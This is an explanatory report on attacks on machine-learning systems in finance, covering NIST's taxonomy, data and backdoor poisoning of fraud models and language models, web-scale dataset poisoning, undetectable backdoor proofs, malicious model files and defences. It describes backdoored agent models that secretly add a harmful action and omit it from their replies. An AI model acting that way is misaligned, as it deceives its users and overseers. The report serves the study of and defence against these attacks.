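# Cybersecurity Threats to Machine-Learning Systems, and How They Differ from Traditional Cyber Risk

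## What is attacked when a machine-learning system is attacked?

Adversarial machine learning is the field of computer security that studies attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against those attacks. An attacker may alter the data a system learns from, craft the inputs it bases decisions on, or collect enough of its answers to work out something confidential. None of these attacks requires a software bug. The field's common vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The report counts more than 11,000 papers posted on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

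### Fitting a model and setting a threshold

A bank that wants to stop fraudulent card payments receives each payment as a row of numbers, called features: the amount, the hour, the country, the time since the card's last use. Past payments also have a label, fraud or not fraud, which the bank often learns only weeks later, when the cardholder disputes the charge or lets it stand. A model is a function that turns the features into a score between 0 and 1, in this case the estimated probability of fraud. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters. Lohn (2020) writes in *Hacking AI*, a Georgetown University primer, that a model can have anywhere from a few parameters to hundreds of billions, and that only one principle matters for understanding the attacks: the model is accurate if its parameters are well tuned and inaccurate otherwise.

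Training is the search for good parameters, and the loss measures how bad the current ones are. A common choice for yes-or-no questions is the logarithmic loss. For a payment that turned out to be fraud, the loss is −log p, where p is the model's score, and for an honest payment it is −log(1 − p). A fraud with a score of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, while the same fraud with a score of 0.02 has a loss of 3.91, so the loss is much larger for confident mistakes than for less confident ones. The training algorithm averages the loss over all past payments, calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that average, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this step, often many thousands of times. Lohn notes that training picks up every pattern it can find, wanted or not. The algorithm uses only the data, so if somebody has slipped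 false rows into the records, it lowers the loss on those rows too.

To turn a fraud score into a decision, the bank needs a threshold above which it refuses a payment. If a wrongly refused payment costs the bank $20 in lost business and phone calls, and a missed fraud costs $180, refusing is cheaper when p × 180 exceeds (1 − p) × 20, where the score p is the probability of fraud. The threshold is therefore 0.1. A toy model with invented parameters starts from −5, adds 0.002 for every dollar and 1.5 for a foreign merchant, and converts the sum s into a score by the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With this model, the bank refuses a $700 payment to a foreign merchant, which scores 0.109, but allows a $600 payment, which scores 0.091. Harvard Magazine's *AI and adversarial attacks* (2019) describes the same effect in credit scoring, where a slight change in an applicant's ratio of debt to total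 credit can be enough to change the decision. Any threshold makes decisions near it sensitive to small changes, and honest customers fall on both sides of it too.

Before using the model, the bank tests it on payments left out of training, because a model can fit old data closely and still do badly on new data. The test estimates the error rate on payments that resemble past ones, but not the error rate against an attacker who deliberately chooses payments the model gets wrong.

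The fraud model is a predictive model, which assigns an input to a class or forecasts a number. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that such systems still made up the majority of industrial applications. A generative model produces new content, such as text or images, that resembles its training data. Both kinds are fitted on the same principle. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Generative models have a longer supply chain. Developers gather the training text from across the internet, a small number of general "foundation models" support a wide range of applications, and a bank that wants a generative model will probably rent or adapt somebody else's.

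Suppose the bank sets up a language model that reads customers' dispute letters, looks up the disputed payments and drafts replies. The model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's letter as a single sequence of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of such applications to this lack of separation between instructions and data.

### What an attacker can touch, stage by stage

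A model's lifecycle runs from data collection through training, testing, deployment, monitoring and retraining to retirement. The attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can influence the system or learn from it, changes over this lifecycle.

Fraudsters produce some of the data collected for the model meant to catch them, because the bank records every payment they make, including small harmless ones. Customers who dispute charges and staff who rule on those disputes determine the labels. If the bank also buys data or takes it from public sources, someone outside the bank controls that data before it arrives.

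During training, an attacker can target the software as well as the data. Vassilev and colleagues list the learning algorithm's source code, the third-party libraries it calls and its random number generator. The model's parameters are numbers in a file, and anyone who can write to that file can change the model without touching any data. A bank that starts from a supplier's model inherits whatever the supplier, or somebody with access to the supplier, put into it. Banks can also train a model jointly by exchanging parameter updates instead of customer records, which is called federated learning, but each bank then has to accept updates from all the others.

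Testing gives an attacker fewer things to tamper with, but someone who can alter the payments held out for testing, or who merely knows what the tests check, has a way to get a bad model approved.

Once a model is deployed, outsiders can choose its inputs. Anyone with a card can send a payment and learn something from the model's output, an approval or refusal. A partner firm that queries the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests from other programs, may see the score itself, which reveals more. Lohn stresses that the model is one link in a chain that runs from inputs through one or more models to a decision and then an action, perhaps with a human in between. This helps the defender, because a simple spending limit may still stop an unusual payment that the fraud model approves. The chain is longer for the bank's letter-reading assistant. An attacker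 can write the letters, perhaps influence other documents that the system retrieves, and through them try to reach connected tools such as the account look-up.

Monitoring and retraining connect the end of the chain to its beginning. The bank investigates alerts, records which ones were real, and uses the results as new labels, so payments the model judged in March become training data in June. An outsider who can only send payments therefore gains some influence over the training data too, after a delay. How much depends on the design. Lohn observes that some models keep learning while in use and others stay frozen after training.

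A model can still reveal sensitive information after it is retired. Lohn gives the example of a company that deletes its patient records after training a diagnostic model. The deletion may not keep the patients' details confidential, because the model has absorbed information about them. By the same reasoning, an old copy of the fraud model on a forgotten server still contains some information about the bank's customers.

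### The NIST classification

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of the lifecycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They divide the lifecycle mainly into training and deployment.

Attackers' goals largely follow the usual triad of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, as when the bank approves a fraudulent payment. An availability breakdown keeps other people from using the system promptly and reliably. The classification calls a breach of confidentiality a privacy compromise, which covers secrets about the model as well as secrets about the people in its training data. For generative systems, the classification adds misuse enablement, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the output,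 as when a customer gets the bank's letter-writing assistant to write a scam message.

Capabilities are what the attacker controls. For predictive systems, these can be part of the training data, the parameters, the source code, the inputs at deployment, or only the ability to send queries. Another entry, "label limit", is a restriction on an attacker who can plant training samples but cannot choose their labels. "Testing data control" means control over the inputs that a deployed model receives, not over the held-out data on which a bank tests its model before release. Generative systems add "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model processes while it runs.

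Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. A thief with a stolen card is at the black-box end of this range, and the bank's own modeller is at the white-box end. A former consultant who remembers which features the model uses but never saw its parameters falls between the two. White-box assumptions are strong, and researchers make them chiefly to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks are the most practical because they use interfaces built for ordinary use. Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows the defence and designs around it, as white-box.

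Their main attack classes fall into the lifecycle as follows.

| Stage | Attack class | What the attacker controls | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection, training, retraining | Data poisoning (changed data teach the model something the attacker wants) | Part of the training data, sometimes the labels | Integrity, availability |
| Training, then deployment | Backdoor poisoning (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) | Training data and later inputs, or source code | Integrity |
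| Training, or purchase of a finished model | Model poisoning (direct changes to the model) | Parameters | Integrity, availability |
| Deployment | Evasion (an altered input makes the model decide wrongly) | Inputs | Integrity |
| Deployment | Energy-latency attack (inputs that make the model slow and costly to run) | Queries | Availability |
| Deployment | Model extraction (copying the model or learning its details) | Queries | Privacy of the model |
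| Deployment | Membership inference, data reconstruction and property inference (learning about the training data) | Queries | Privacy of the data |
| Deployment, generative only | Direct prompting, including "jailbreaks" (a user's own prompts defeat the restrictions) | Queries | Integrity, availability, privacy, misuse |
| Deployment, generative only | Indirect prompt injection (text from a third party acts as an instruction) | Documents or web pages the model reads | Integrity, availability, privacy |
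| After release, generative only | Fine-tuning circumvention (further training removes safeguards) | Parameters | Misuse |

The table lists the goals of poisoning and backdoor attacks on predictive models. Against a language model, these attacks can serve other goals too, since a planted word may work as a universal jailbreak. Backdoor poisoning also spans the training and deployment stages, and Vassilev and colleagues describe it as the only kind of attack in the literature that requires control of both training data and deployment inputs.

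The classification leaves attacks on the platform to traditional cybersecurity, so it does not cover an ordinary break-in at the server that stores the fraud model. An attacker may well get the model's parameters through such a break-in, however.

### How the subject reached finance

Bankers joined discussions of attacks on AI systems early. Phil Venables of Goldman Sachs moderated a panel on how such systems might be attacked, at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019). Official interest in banks' use of AI was also growing. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek wide range of views* (2021) listed fraud prevention first among the uses on which five US agencies wanted information.

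*Powering the Digital Economy* (Boukherouaa, Shabsigh and colleagues, 2021), a paper for financial policymakers published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in October 2021, sorts the attacks into three groups: data poisoning attacks, input attacks (the paper's term for evasion), and model extraction or inversion attacks, which try to recover the model or its training data. It treats membership inference, finding out whether a particular record was in the training set, as a variant of the last group. The paper presents its authors' views, which are not necessarily those of the IMF.

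Boukherouaa and colleagues take their general description of these threats from Comiter (2019). *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that the attacks arise from inherent limits of the algorithms, not from programmers' mistakes. Its overview covers only input attacks and poisoning. Boukherouaa and colleagues add a group that includes model copying and membership inference. This group fits the description rather badly, because they write that the new threats focus on manipulating data, and someone may be able to copy a model just by sending queries and recording the answers. The group also combines losses that fall on different people. Copying a bank's fraud model hurts the bank, whereas membership inference exposes its customers, and the NIST classification separates the two.

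Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called Comiter's paper "pretty decent" but objected to its term "AI attack" (Boston Global Forum, *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center*, 2019). He said that security researchers know these attacks as "adversarial learning" and that a search for "AI attack" turns up nothing.

In about a page on cybersecurity, Boukherouaa and colleagues make several claims definite enough to check:

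- Machine-learning systems face new threats on top of the traditional ones, and the new threats exploit inherent limitations of the algorithms.
- Data poisoning requires privileged access to the model and to training information.
- A poisoned model may be undetectable as long as its malicious behaviour does not interfere with regular diagnostic tests.
- Input attacks can mislead a system through changes that human eyes cannot perceive.
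- Attackers can carry out extraction and inversion with read-only access, possibly through a business API, and current privacy laws are not designed for inversion.
- Models in financial institutions need "constant oversight to certify that such attacks are detected consistently and managed promptly".

The claim about privileged access conflicts with an earlier one by Lohn, who wrote in December 2020 that neither poisoning nor evasion requires a direct break-in to the machine-learning system. The demand for certified detection is also hard to reconcile with the warning about undetectable models, since no oversight process can be certified to find attacks that leave no trace in the tests it runs.

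The list does not include prompt injection, which is unsurprising because it dates from 2021, a year before chatbots became a mass product. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Shabsigh and Boukherouaa, 2023), a follow-up by two of the same authors, covers the newer technology.

### Target, tool and plain failure

"AI cyber risk" can mean an attack on an AI system or an attack carried out with one. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a guide for organisations that have to plan for both, distinguishes securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. The roadmap in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (May 2026) still had an initial public draft and a final version to come.

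For the bank, the difference is whether the attack has to defeat a person or a model. If a criminal uses a language model to write a convincing message and a cardholder hands over a password, AI was the tool and the cardholder was deceived. If a criminal shapes a payment so that the fraud model scores it below 0.1, the attack defeated the model, and the criminal may not have used AI at all. Some attacks fit both categories, and NIST draws its areas as overlapping circles. Vassilev and colleagues describe one such technique, in which one language model writes prompts to attack another and a judge decides which of them worked.

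Models also fail when nobody attacks them. Boukherouaa and colleagues give the example of US credit scores in the acute phase of the COVID-19 pandemic. Aggregate scores improved despite record job losses and rising defaults, because the algorithms did not account for temporary relief measures. This is drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The NIST classification leaves out such failures because no adversary causes them, but a bank has to consider them because it cannot tell drift from an attack by the miss rate alone. If its fraud model misses twice as much fraud in June as in March, customers may have changed their habits, thieves may have found a way to stay below the detection threshold, or somebody may have tampered with the data used for the last retraining.

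## How can a model be corrupted before it is put to use?

If 99 numbers equal 100 and one outlier equals 10,100, their mean is 200 and their median is 100. If the outlier were also 100, both would be 100. An attacker who controls the outlier can set the mean to any value, since adding 100 to the outlier raises the mean by 1. To do the same to the median, the attacker would have to control half the numbers.

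Both calculations are very simple cases of training. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, so a number affects it more the further away it lies. The median minimises the sum of plain distances, which gives every number equal influence regardless of how far away it is. Robust training applies the same idea to data poisoning by limiting how much any single example can change the parameters, for instance by clipping extreme values.

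The limit also weakens the influence of extreme examples that are genuine. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, the median label is "honest", and a model that always followed the majority would approve every payment. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses this problem for data in which rare examples carry much of the signal. A higher clipping level keeps more of that signal but also gives poisoned examples more influence, so the defender can only balance the loss of signal against the damage from poisoning.

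The analogy with the median also fails in a way that matters more for security, because a median is one number for all the data, whereas a model gives different answers to different inputs, and an attacker may care about only a few of them. Suppose that an attacker made 50 of a million payments, and that only those 50 have a certain odd string in the merchant reference. The median of all the payments would barely change, but the attacker could set the median of those 50 to any value, because no honest payments contain that string.

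### From general damage to hidden triggers

Indiscriminate poisoning, the crudest kind, makes a model worse at everything. Halder and colleagues trained language models on text with varying shares of random poison and compared each with an otherwise identical model trained on clean text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for better models. They prove that if the training objective varies smoothly with the poisoned share, the damage normally grows with the square of that share, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. In their experiments, the damage grew with other powers of the share, which changed with the model's size and the length of training. In a simplified model that they solve exactly, the power can be as low as 0.5, depending on how common extreme values are. At that power, a tenth of the poison does about a third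 of the damage. Small amounts may therefore do more damage than the smooth theory predicts. Still, the damage depends on the share of bad data, which is hard for an attacker to raise in a very large dataset, and a bank would see the result in its ordinary accuracy tests.

Targeted poisoning is meant to change a model's output for one input or a small group of inputs while leaving its overall accuracy unchanged. For example, a thief who plans to use stolen cards at a particular shop would want the training data to include fraudulent payments to that shop labeled "honest".

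In clean-label poisoning, the attacker corrupts the model through the choice of training examples, all of which are correctly labeled. This suits an attacker who cannot choose the labels. For example, a thief could spend months using his own card to make legitimate payments, each at three in the morning to a new foreign merchant. The bank correctly labels these payments as legitimate, and the model learns that this combination of time and merchant is safe. Checking the labels does not reveal the attack, because they are all correct.

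The toy fraud model from the previous section starts at −5, adds 0.002 for every dollar and 1.5 for a foreign merchant, and refuses payments with a score above 0.1. Training can give it a backdoor, which stays hidden until a trigger sets it off. Suppose the model has one more feature, x, which is 1 if the merchant reference contains a certain string and 0 otherwise, with a weight w that starts at zero. For the logarithmic loss, the slope of a payment's loss with respect to w is (p − y)x, where p is the score and y is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest payment. Payments without the string have x = 0, so they do not affect w. The attacker's payments all have the string and the label "honest", so their slope is p, which is positive, and every training step on them lowers w.

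Suppose w ends up at −4. A $2,000 payment to a foreign merchant has the sum −5 + 4 + 1.5 = 0.5 and a score of 0.62, so the bank refuses it. Adding the string to the payment's reference lowers the sum to −3.5 and the score to 0.029, and the payment goes through. Clean test payments never contain the string, and the poisoned rows change the other weights only a little, so the scores of those payments hardly change and a test on held-out data does not reveal the problem.

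The slope formula also suggests why an attacker might need a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the training data. If the algorithm adjusts the parameters after each row, the poisoned rows lower w by the same amount whether a thousand or a million clean rows lie between them. In large neural networks, however, the same parameters affect the output for many inputs, so training on clean data can overwrite what the model learned from the poisoned examples, and only experiments can show how much remains.

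### Does the attacker need privileged access?

Most research around 2021 did not test the claim by Boukherouaa and colleagues that poisoning requires privileged access. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a very large literature simply assumed an attacker who could edit the training set. They asked how an attacker could do this and found two ways that require no inside knowledge and no help from the people who build the dataset.

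One way to corrupt a model is to buy expired web domains that once hosted images in its training set. Copyright, privacy concerns and storage costs keep curators of large image collections from publishing the images themselves, so they publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the curator and later users see different things at the same address. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because building it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in that time. To check whether people still downloaded such collections, the team bought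 six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, and served an error message instead.

Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, is far more than an attacker needs. On a local copy, the team replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the collection), all at addresses on domains that were for sale for $1,000 in total, and trained an image model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong class that the attacker wanted. Attacks meant to make a safety filter treat a particular picture as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker in this experiment could not change the captions, so the team looked for addresses whose existing captions suited the purpose. The attack therefore needs no control over labels, though it is not quite clean-label poisoning because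 the new images no longer match their captions.

The other attack targets Wikipedia, a staple of language-model training. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes in most cases. A malicious edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the site ten minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles, and into a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They calculated these percentages from past edit records, without editing any articles themselves, and concede that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker's percentages well below these.

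Whether poisoning requires privileged access depends on where the data come from, so the IMF paper's statement is wrong for models that learn from the open web but holds up better for later stages of training. Developers of language models begin with pretraining on huge amounts of general text, then fine-tune on smaller sets that they select or commission. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish these stages by access in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*: anyone can post text that ends up in pretraining data, whereas attacks on the later stages assume access that ordinary web users lack. A bank's own fraud records fit neither case neatly, because the bank's security protects them but fraudsters generate some of the entries.

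### Does a larger model need more poison?

Earlier research typically assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to corrupt. At a share of 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million of 260 billion tokens, or roughly 155,000 longish documents. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls this assumption unrealistic because no attacker would plant so much. Its researchers worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute to test whether a fixed number of documents is enough, however large the training set.

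Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and with double the tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

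The behaviour they implanted was harmless and easy to measure. Every poisoned document began with a snippet of normal text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team compared the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. Attacks with 100 documents all failed, but attacks with 250 worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

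In further experiments, the team poisoned a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. They also poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger would make a model answer harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that nobody has closely studied how practical this would be.

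The "near-constant" number of documents could still rise slowly with model size, because the experiments show only that the threshold lies between 100, which failed at every size, and 250, which succeeded at every size. The attack was similarly strong across sizes, which makes a large rise less likely, but 13 billion parameters is well below the size of today's leading models. More importantly, the team acknowledges that it did not check whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product, and that it did not demonstrate a successful attack from end to end. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

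Work from 2026 fills part of this gap, though the results do not all agree. Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining text of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent, a system that carries out commands on a computer. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, or about half a million short documents, the backdoor survived every later stage, and it survived better in the larger models. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model still misbehaved in at least one of 32 attempts on 1.4% of the triggered prompts, but this figure comes from a single run. All their models trained on the same amount of text, so the study does not retest whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

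The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in models, describes an earlier experiment that also poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three of the four implanted behaviours, namely producing gibberish, spreading false beliefs and leaking prompts, lasted measurably through later training. The fourth, disabling the model's refusals, lasted less well. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, poisoning 2% of 4,500 fine-tuning examples created a backdoor with a success rate above 90%, but it stopped working after clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Later clean training may therefore remove a backdoor, but a bank that relies on this is assuming that any backdoor in its model is of the kind that can be removed this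 way.

Other fine-tuning studies support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the numbers they report vary widely. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately over 161 runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers adapters, small sets of extra parameters that users train on top of a finished model. In its experiments, 15 poisoned examples were enough for reliable success with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 23 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The figure of 250 therefore applies only to one simple behaviour and one stage of training. The finding that adding clean data does little to dilute a backdoor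 has held up so far, and in several of these experiments larger models were easier to corrupt.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The IMF paper warns of undetectable poisoned models, and ordinary benchmarks do fail to detect them. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, while an otherwise identical clean model averaged 58.3%.

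Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved a much stronger result, that an attacker who trains a model can plant an undetectable backdoor in it. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to build a loan classifier. The firm delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can make the model approve any loan application by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. The firm could sell this as a service.

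One of their constructions uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can compute a short string for any message that others can verify but cannot forge. The dishonest firm adds a check to the finished model that tests whether certain low-order digits of the application form a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the model gives the answer the firm wants, and otherwise it gives the honest model's answer. The theorem states that if nobody can forge signatures, no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows at most like a power of the problem's size) that only sends inputs to the honest and altered models can find an input on which they differ. The bank can therefore test for years without finding the backdoor. Even somebody who has seen several doctored applications cannot make a new one. The method works for any classifier, but the guarantee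 covers only auditors who are limited to sending queries. An auditor who could read the model's parameters might notice the added check.

A second theorem, which applies to a narrower class of models, covers auditors who see everything, including the parameters, the training data and the random numbers used in training. In the method of random Fourier features, the algorithm draws a large set of wave-shaped functions at random, passes the inputs through them and then fits a simple model to the results. The dishonest firm runs this exact algorithm on the data the bank prescribed, but replaces the random draws with others that have a hidden structure. To tell these from honest draws, an auditor would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as the hardest cases of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A similar result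 covers a simple kind of neural network with one hidden layer, but it assumes instead that it is hard to find a planted pattern in random data. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm solves these problems, but nobody has proved it.

These results show that a customer who does not trust the trainer cannot rule out a backdoor by testing, but they do not show that any existing model has one. The theorem about fully informed auditors does not extend to deep networks or language models trained in the usual way. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave other training algorithms as an open question.

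The result also has little bearing on outsiders who slip bad data into somebody else's training set. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning would leave traces that a fully informed auditor could find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers a proof of a related claim. Suppose an attacker teaches a model a secret trigger rule through the labels of poisoned examples. The training procedure can then learn the rule from that many examples, so a defender with as many examples can use the same procedure to learn it too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the trigger depended on a simple secret, and both did no better than chance when it depended on a cryptographically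 hard one.

The argument is short and looks sound, but its premise favours the defender by assuming they already have labelled examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which a bank that suspects nothing would not have. Kaneko also states explicitly that the proof concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. The proof also leaves out poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against the secret.

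### Models, files and libraries from elsewhere

Few organisations train everything themselves, and anyone can publish a model for them to download. Pallakonda and colleagues acted as a dishonest publisher and fine-tuned two freely available models to work well as agents until a certain condition held. Once it did, the models added a harmful action to nearly every task and did not mention it in their replies. Most users choose a model by its benchmark results, which did not distinguish these models from clean ones. The backdoor is in the model's parameters, where a conventional virus scanner has nothing to look for.

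A model file can also carry conventional malicious code. Developers who use PyTorch, a popular framework for training neural networks, have long saved their models in Python's "pickle" format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call arbitrary functions. Loading the file can therefore run an attacker's code before the model makes any predictions.

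In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models of this kind on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Loading either file ran code that opened a connection through which an attacker could control the victim's computer. The uploaders had compressed the files in an unusual way, and the site's scanner did not flag them. Hugging Face removed both after the report. This was an ordinary software compromise that did not involve the models' parameters, and the same code would have worked in a file with no model.

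Attackers can also corrupt a model through the software libraries used to train it. In December 2024 attackers broke into the release process of Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition library, and published versions that installed a cryptocurrency miner. This attack was also entirely conventional, and the attackers wanted computing power, not influence over models. But with the same access they could have changed the training code, and every model trained with those versions would have been suspect.

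Buying or borrowing data creates the same dependence at an earlier step. A buyer seldom sees how the seller collected the records or who labelled them. Poisoned data may also pass from one dataset into another and reach a model under the second dataset's name. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely download the largest image collections whole and mostly use them to build smaller ones.

### What the defences stop, and what they miss

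Curators can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Users then discard every file whose hash does not match. Carlini and colleagues found that of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. Website owners had resized or re-encoded the rest for innocent reasons, so a strict check would discard more than half of the images still online. Looser hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can craft a different image that still matches. The maintainers of six datasets began publishing hashes after the team warned them, but three collections released later in 2023 came without any. A hash only shows that a file is the one the curator saw, so it does not help if the file was bad from the start.

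The team proposed that Wikipedia's snapshot program visit articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place much longer. Volunteers take an average of 2.5 hours to spot vandalism, so about 90% of articles would be safe from a single malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Lengthening this window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Both estimates assume that the attacker does not keep restoring the edit from new accounts and that a human reader can recognise it as bad.

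Filtering the training data is difficult because an attack needs so few poisoned documents. If 100 are too few and 250 are enough, as in the gibberish experiment, a filter has to catch 60% of 250 planted documents but 99% of 10,000, and an attacker can easily plant more. Hu and colleagues add that their poisoned documents read like ordinary prose, which makes them hard for a filter to detect. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, simple anomaly detection also failed against poisoned preference data. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) instead rewrites the training data, so that nobody has to identify the poisoned items. This should work best against triggers that depend on exact wording, but a rewrite that preserves meaning would presumably also preserve a false statement.

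Robust aggregation applies the median to models that several parties train together. Suppose eleven banks jointly train the toy fraud model. Ten of them propose leaving the weight w at zero, and a compromised one proposes −4. The average of the proposals is −0.36 and the median is 0, so the attack fails. But the median would also discard a correction from an honest bank that is the first to meet a new kind of fraud, because the other ten would propose no change. The method also depends on the attacker controlling fewer than half of the participants, which is a safer assumption with eleven regulated banks than with a crowd of anonymous contributors.

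Scanning a finished model for backdoors can work, but much depends on what the defender has access to. Pallakonda and colleagues detected their own attack in three ways. First, with access to the parameters, they made the model choose unlikely outputs more often, which revealed traces of the hidden behaviour. Second, they compared the parameters with those of a clean model trained by the same recipe. A site like Hugging Face might be able to train such a model, but an ordinary user could not. Third, they used a monitor that checked every action before the agent carried it out. It caught all the malicious actions and wrongly stopped 1.73% of the legitimate ones, which would mean 173 false alarms a day in a system that takes 10,000 legitimate actions daily. The malicious actions were all copies of a single command, so the perfect detection rate shows that the monitor is consistent, but not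 how well it would detect a different attack. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues imply that no efficient scanner can detect every backdoor.

If a scanner cannot determine whether a model has a backdoor, a bank might try to disable any backdoor without finding it. It could train the delivered model a little further on its own data, but the signature-based backdoor can be built to survive this. It could also add random noise to every input. This disables a backdoor that relies on tiny changes to the input, but only if the bank knows roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who expects the noise can use larger ones.

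Safer file formats prevent a model file from running code when it is loaded. The safetensors format, for example, stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but those numbers can still contain a backdoor. Digital signatures on model files have a similar limit. They prove who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, which stops impostors and tampered copies, but a dishonest publisher can still sign a backdoored model.

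To protect itself against the firm that trains its model, the bank would need proof that the training was done correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss using cryptographic methods that let one computer prove to another that it ran a given program correctly. The firm would also have to prove that it drew its random numbers honestly, or take them from the bank, because controlling those numbers alone is enough to hide a backdoor. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. It also protects only a bank that already knows which algorithm and data it wants and is just renting the computers, not one that relies on the firm's expertise to make those choices.

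## How can a chosen input make a sound model decide wrongly?

A bank can train its own fraud model on clean data with the right algorithm, and a thief may still get a stolen card past it. Even a good model is wrong about some payments, and the thief can search for one of them. This search is an evasion attack, and researchers call the altered input it produces an adversarial example.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

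An evasion attack is an optimisation problem. Let x be the features of a fraudulent payment, p(x) its fraud score, and τ the bank's threshold. The attacker looks for a payment x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to p(x′) ≤ τ and x′ ∈ A,

where d measures how far x′ departs from the original payment and A is the set of payments that the attacker is able to make.

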